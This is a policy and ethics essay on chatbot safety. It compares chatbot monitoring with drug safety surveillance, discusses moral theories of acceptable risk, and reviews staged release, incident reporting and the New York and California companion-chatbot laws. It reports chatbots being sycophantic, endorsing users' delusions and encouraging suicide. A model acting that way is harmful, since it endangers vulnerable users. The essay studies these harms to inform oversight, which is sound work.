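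About 1.9 million Americans had taken troglitazone, and the FDA had received reports of 94 cases of liver failure, or roughly one in 20,000 patients. At that rate, the trials had about a 12% chance of including at least one case. But the trials did show raised liver enzymes, a much more common warning sign. The equivalent for a chatbot is testing for sycophancy rather than waiting for someone to become psychotic. The failure of the liver tests also shows that a warning protects few people if it depends on somebody busy remembering to act on it.

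### Where the comparison fails

Developers replace their models every few months, whereas troglitazone was the same molecule in 2000 as in 1997. By the time a family has found the chat logs and reported a death, the model involved may no longer be in use. The report is still useful if the newer model has the same tendency, but somebody has to test that model to find out.

A prescription also records a dose. OpenAI can see how long each person spends on ChatGPT, but nobody has worked out how to measure a dose of chatbot use, since two hundred messages about a spreadsheet are not the same exposure as two hundred about a conspiracy. Nobody systematically collects outcomes either. When a user stops writing, the company can't tell whether that person has recovered, died or switched to another chatbot.

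The biggest difference is how common the harm is without the product. Sudden liver failure with no obvious cause affects about one person in a million each year, so 94 cases among troglitazone users stood out. Suicide is far more common. About 27,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in any three months even if chatbots had no effect, so if a model raised that number by half a percent, or about 135 deaths, the increase would not stand out from chance variation.

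Chatbots are easier to monitor than drugs in one respect, because investigators can read in a transcript exactly what the chatbot wrote before a death. They cannot tell from a damaged liver which drug damaged it. Developers can also act faster than drug makers. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day.

### Whether a large benefit can justify a small toll

A warm, agreeable model with 100 million users might make most of them feel slightly better each week and contribute to ten deaths a year. These figures are invented, but participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues did value having someone to talk to immediately, without judgment and at little cost. The researchers also cite evidence that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, especially when users reveal that they are vulnerable. A developer may therefore be unable to remove all of the danger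 without losing some of the comfort.

Some philosophers would add up the gains and losses. Alastair Norcross has pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it acceptable to keep the higher one for convenience. If many small benefits can outweigh a few deaths on the road, they might also outweigh rare deaths among a chatbot's users. Making the model less warm could also lead to deaths, since some lonely people would lose the conversation that sustained them, and nobody would report those deaths to the company.

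T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is an objection to adding up benefits in this way. A technician is trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think the station should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable. Similarly, no user who loses a few compliments has a complaint as serious as that of a person the chatbot has encouraged to die. A further, practical objection is that a company measures daily visits much more easily than deaths, so its sums will tend to favour the popular model.

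Under Scanlon's approach, which compares people one at a time, anyone exposed to grave risk is owed protection no matter how much others gain. Taken strictly, this seems to forbid far too much. Air travel and vaccination both kill a few people, and any chatbot with a billion users eventually would too. Johann Frick and others reply that the risk each person faces beforehand matters, not who turns out to be unlucky. Nearly everyone can accept a tiny risk in return for a benefit to themselves.

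That reply works for the average user of the warm model, whose risk of one in 10 million a year equals that of driving about eight miles in the US. But if all ten deaths occur among the one user in 1,000 who is at risk, each of those 100,000 people faces a risk of one in 10,000, equal to driving about 8,000 miles, and may benefit no more from the model than anyone else. The developer knows this group exists, so it cannot use the average to justify the group's risk. The reply fails completely for someone like Suzanne Adams, who was not the chatbot's user and gained nothing from it.

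Users' consent does not settle what developers owe them either. A person who is becoming manic may not recognise the danger. Vecchione and colleagues describe people who understood the risks but kept using the chatbot because they had no other support, a situation the researchers call a "structurally unfair tradeoff". Taking the chatbot away without replacing it would make that unfairness worse.

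The two positions differ more in their reasons than in what they require of developers. If a developer can stop the model endorsing delusions by making it slightly less warm, both require it to do so. OpenAI's October 2025 update suggests that developers can prevent much of the danger with similarly small sacrifices. The positions disagree about the danger that remains after developers take these precautions. The more convincing view is that the model's benefits can justify releasing it despite that danger, provided the developer keeps looking for ways to reduce it and does not leave the victims to bear the losses alone.

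Vaccines offer a model for sharing that cost. An American fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, pays people injured by a vaccine without requiring them to prove fault. One cent a year per ChatGPT user would raise $12 million. Deciding whom to pay would be difficult. The vaccine fund has a list of recognised injuries and the time within which each should appear, and nobody could yet write such a list for chatbots.

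### When ignorance is a fault

In her 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance", Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. He did not know of the danger, but would have if he had read his medical journal. Most people blame him anyway. His ignorance excuses him only if he had a good reason for it.

Gideon Rosen objects that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance traces back to something they knew was wrong when they did it, and that this is rarely possible to establish. The doctor may have sincerely believed he was up to date, in which case he did nothing he thought wrong, either when he skipped the journal or when he treated the baby.

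By that standard, the public evidence about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is inconclusive, because nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI believed it was wrong to go ahead without a sycophancy test. But Rosen's objection is about blaming individuals. A company can assign someone to look for known dangers, and the public can hold the company responsible for doing so without proving that any employee believed they were acting wrongly.

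Developers' duty to look for dangers is limited because they cannot investigate every one that anybody has suggested. The duty is strongest when the possible harm is grave, someone credible has already described it, and testing for it takes little effort. Encouragement of suicide met all of these conditions by the spring of 2023. A delusion that takes months to develop in a person with no history of illness probably did not, so the earliest developers have a better excuse for missing it. The fourth premise is true only of dangers that a reasonable search would not have revealed, and developers no longer have that excuse once harm has been reported.

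### What a developer can do, and at what cost

Testing with simulated at-risk users is the cheapest precaution and has the most evidence behind it. A large developer can afford to simulate tens of thousands of conversations. Many of the failures this reveals are worth fixing, even though nobody has shown that better test scores mean fewer people are harmed.

**Gradual release.** A developer can give a new model to a small share of users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly audience is 12 million people, and by OpenAI's 2025 percentages, about 18,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the model failed badly with one in 1,000 of those 18,000, reviewers would have about 18 failures to find that week, while a full release would have caused about 1,800. If it failed with one in 10,000, the one percent release would still produce about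 two failures a week.

A staged release only works if the company measures the right thing. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small group first, but it measured what users liked. The trial also has to last long enough. Delusional spirals can take weeks to develop, so the first stage might need a month or two, which is a long delay for a company whose rivals release new models frequently. The people in the first group also bear the risk for everyone else. Asking for volunteers would be fairer, but people in crisis, whom the trial needs to include, may be less likely to volunteer.

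When a developer learns of a death or psychiatric emergency that may involve its chatbot, it could report the case to a public body within 15 days, as drug companies do. A useful report would include the model version, how much the person had used the chatbot in the preceding weeks and, with the family's permission, the conversations. Developers could also report dangerous replies that hurt nobody, much as pilots report near misses. Such replies are far more common than deaths, so a pattern would appear sooner.

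Administration would cost little compared with training a model. But the evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and reports about chatbots would be harder to interpret. They could show that several companies' models make the same mistake, but not how often chatbots cause suicide. Press attention would also affect how many reports were filed.

**Outside access to data.** Most of what is known about failure rates in real use comes from OpenAI. Independent researchers could check its figures if they were allowed to run their own graders on its conversations inside a secure system, without taking any messages away. With patients' consent, they could also link chat logs to medical records. Outside access costs more than the other measures and puts very private material at some risk, but it is the only one likely to show whether the tests measure the right behaviours.

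To withdraw a model quickly, a company needs to decide beforehand what would trigger the withdrawal and who can order it. It also needs a safe model to go back to, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Sudden replacement upsets people who are attached to a model, so it makes sense to reserve it for dangerous faults and give notice of ordinary changes.

### What California and New York require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, 2025). Operators must make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" and refer the user to a crisis service (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Fenwick, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The law covers adults as well as children, but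 its safety protocol concerns suicide and self-harm, not delusion.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule about suicide and lets injured people sue. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not require them to report what happened to the users. A rise in referrals could mean more people in crisis, better detection or more false alarms. Such a count would also include many of ChatGPT's referrals to Adam Raine as cases where the safeguard worked.

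An earlier draft of the bill, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in July 2025, would have required operators to undergo independent audits and report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The legislature removed both requirements before passing the bill.

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm. The bill came close to the strict moral position that each person is owed protection however much others benefit. No amount of testing can show that a language model is incapable of a given reply, so a court could have read the bill as a ban on companion chatbots for children.

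California's newest statute requires reasonable precautions. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). Most of its duties begin in July 2027 and protect only children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, children may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not remember earlier conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures against excessive flattery.

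| Duty | New York | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Not required | Not required | Risk assessment for children, with evaluation results |
| Gradual release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reporting | Not required | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Public channels for complaints, but no duty to report deaths to the state |
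| Outside access to data | Not required | The state publishes the yearly figures | Independent audits, with only summaries made public |
| Fast withdrawal | No specific duty | No specific duty, but people who sue can seek a court order | No specific duty, but the attorney general can seek a court order |

SB 1119 is the strongest of the three, but it has several gaps. If an operator learns that a child has died or been seriously hurt because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, but it does not have to tell a regulator. When operators detect a threat of self-harm, the statute lets them offer the child a direct connection to a helpline instead of alerting a parent, although Lecher writes that they must alert parents.

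The definition of psychological harm may also leave out some of the children most at risk. It covers severe harm that is foreseeable "to a reasonable child", so an operator could argue that it need not consider harm to a child prone to psychosis. Physical harm has no such limit, so the risk assessment should still cover suicide.

The first audits are not due until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including Character.AI, are exempt until 2032. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists no such exemption in its summary of the June 2026 draft. That draft provided for annual audits and a way for qualified researchers to study anonymised audit data, and it required operators to consider evidence from actual use. Business groups had objected to the cost, especially for startups. SB 1119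 also deletes SB 243's reminder for children to take a break every three hours, apparently from January 2027. Its own safeguards begin six months later, so there may be a gap in protection.

### Other states and the federal agencies

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that a patchwork of laws could burden companies while doing little to protect children, and argues for targeted safeguards and parental controls rather than age verification, content restrictions and bans. Restricting chatbots does risk cutting people off from useful help, but testing and incident reporting take nothing away from users, so that risk is not a strong objection to them.

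The patchwork of state laws may also be less of a problem than it sounds. Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, find them mostly similar. Oregon's law, for example, takes effect in January 2027. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, interrupt with a referral and file yearly reports, and it lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). If most states copy the same crisis-referral rule, companies will find it easier to comply, but the laws will also share that rule's weakness on delusion.

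In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm before and after release. The answers could show what each company knew and when, but the order does not require them to run any tests. A year later the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over wider AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

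The FDA has more experience of this problem than any other American agency, but its powers over chatbots depend on what the maker intends them for. Software meant to treat depression can be a medical device, while a general assistant that people use for the same purpose usually is not. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, including what evidence makers should provide before approval and how to monitor products afterwards. The agency had not authorised any such product by then.

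This arrangement puts a heavier burden on a company that builds a therapy chatbot and tests it on patients than on one that makes no medical claims, however many distressed people use the second company's product. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a bulletin from the US Congress's audit office, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The FDA or Congress could close part of this gap by basing duties on how many people use a product for their mental health, which the developer can estimate from its traffic.

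### A proposal to monitor by age group

In *The Watchtower Imperative* (October 2026), Williams and Scurrell, two former members of OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, propose a system closer to drug monitoring. They argue that developers test their models as if every user were a typical adult. They want independent evaluators to run constant tests with simulated users of different ages, have specialists such as child psychologists investigate the failures, and monitor real use against a separate baseline for each age group.

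Separate baselines can reveal a change that an average hides. Suppose 5% of users are teenagers, and 2% of sessions in every age group last more than three hours. If an update doubles that share among teenagers and changes nothing else, the overall figure rises only from 2% to 2.1%. That rise would be easy to miss, but a chart for teenagers alone would show the doubling. Williams and Scurrell also propose that evaluators escalate findings by severity, so a single grave incident could trigger action when thousands of minor ones would not. This suits rare severe failures much better than waiting for many complaints.

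The proposal has not been tried. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the traits they use to describe each age group, such as the ability to stop using a product, still need validating. They also acknowledge that the effects of AI would be hard to monitor separately from everything else in people's lives, and that evaluators could become too close to the companies. Their paper does not estimate the system's cost. Errors in age estimation would also put some users in the wrong group.

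Age is also the wrong way to group many of the people discussed here. Williams and Scurrell divide life into six stages, and their main concern for adults aged 26 to 64 is that people with authority will trust a mistaken answer. Eugene Torres and Stein-Erik Soelberg were in that age group. Their conversations would have counted towards the baseline for ordinary adults, where a few people losing touch with reality would barely change the average. Evaluators could keep additional baselines for conversations that run through the night, return to the same grand theory for weeks or show signs of mania. They would need the companies' data, and no law described here gives them access to it.
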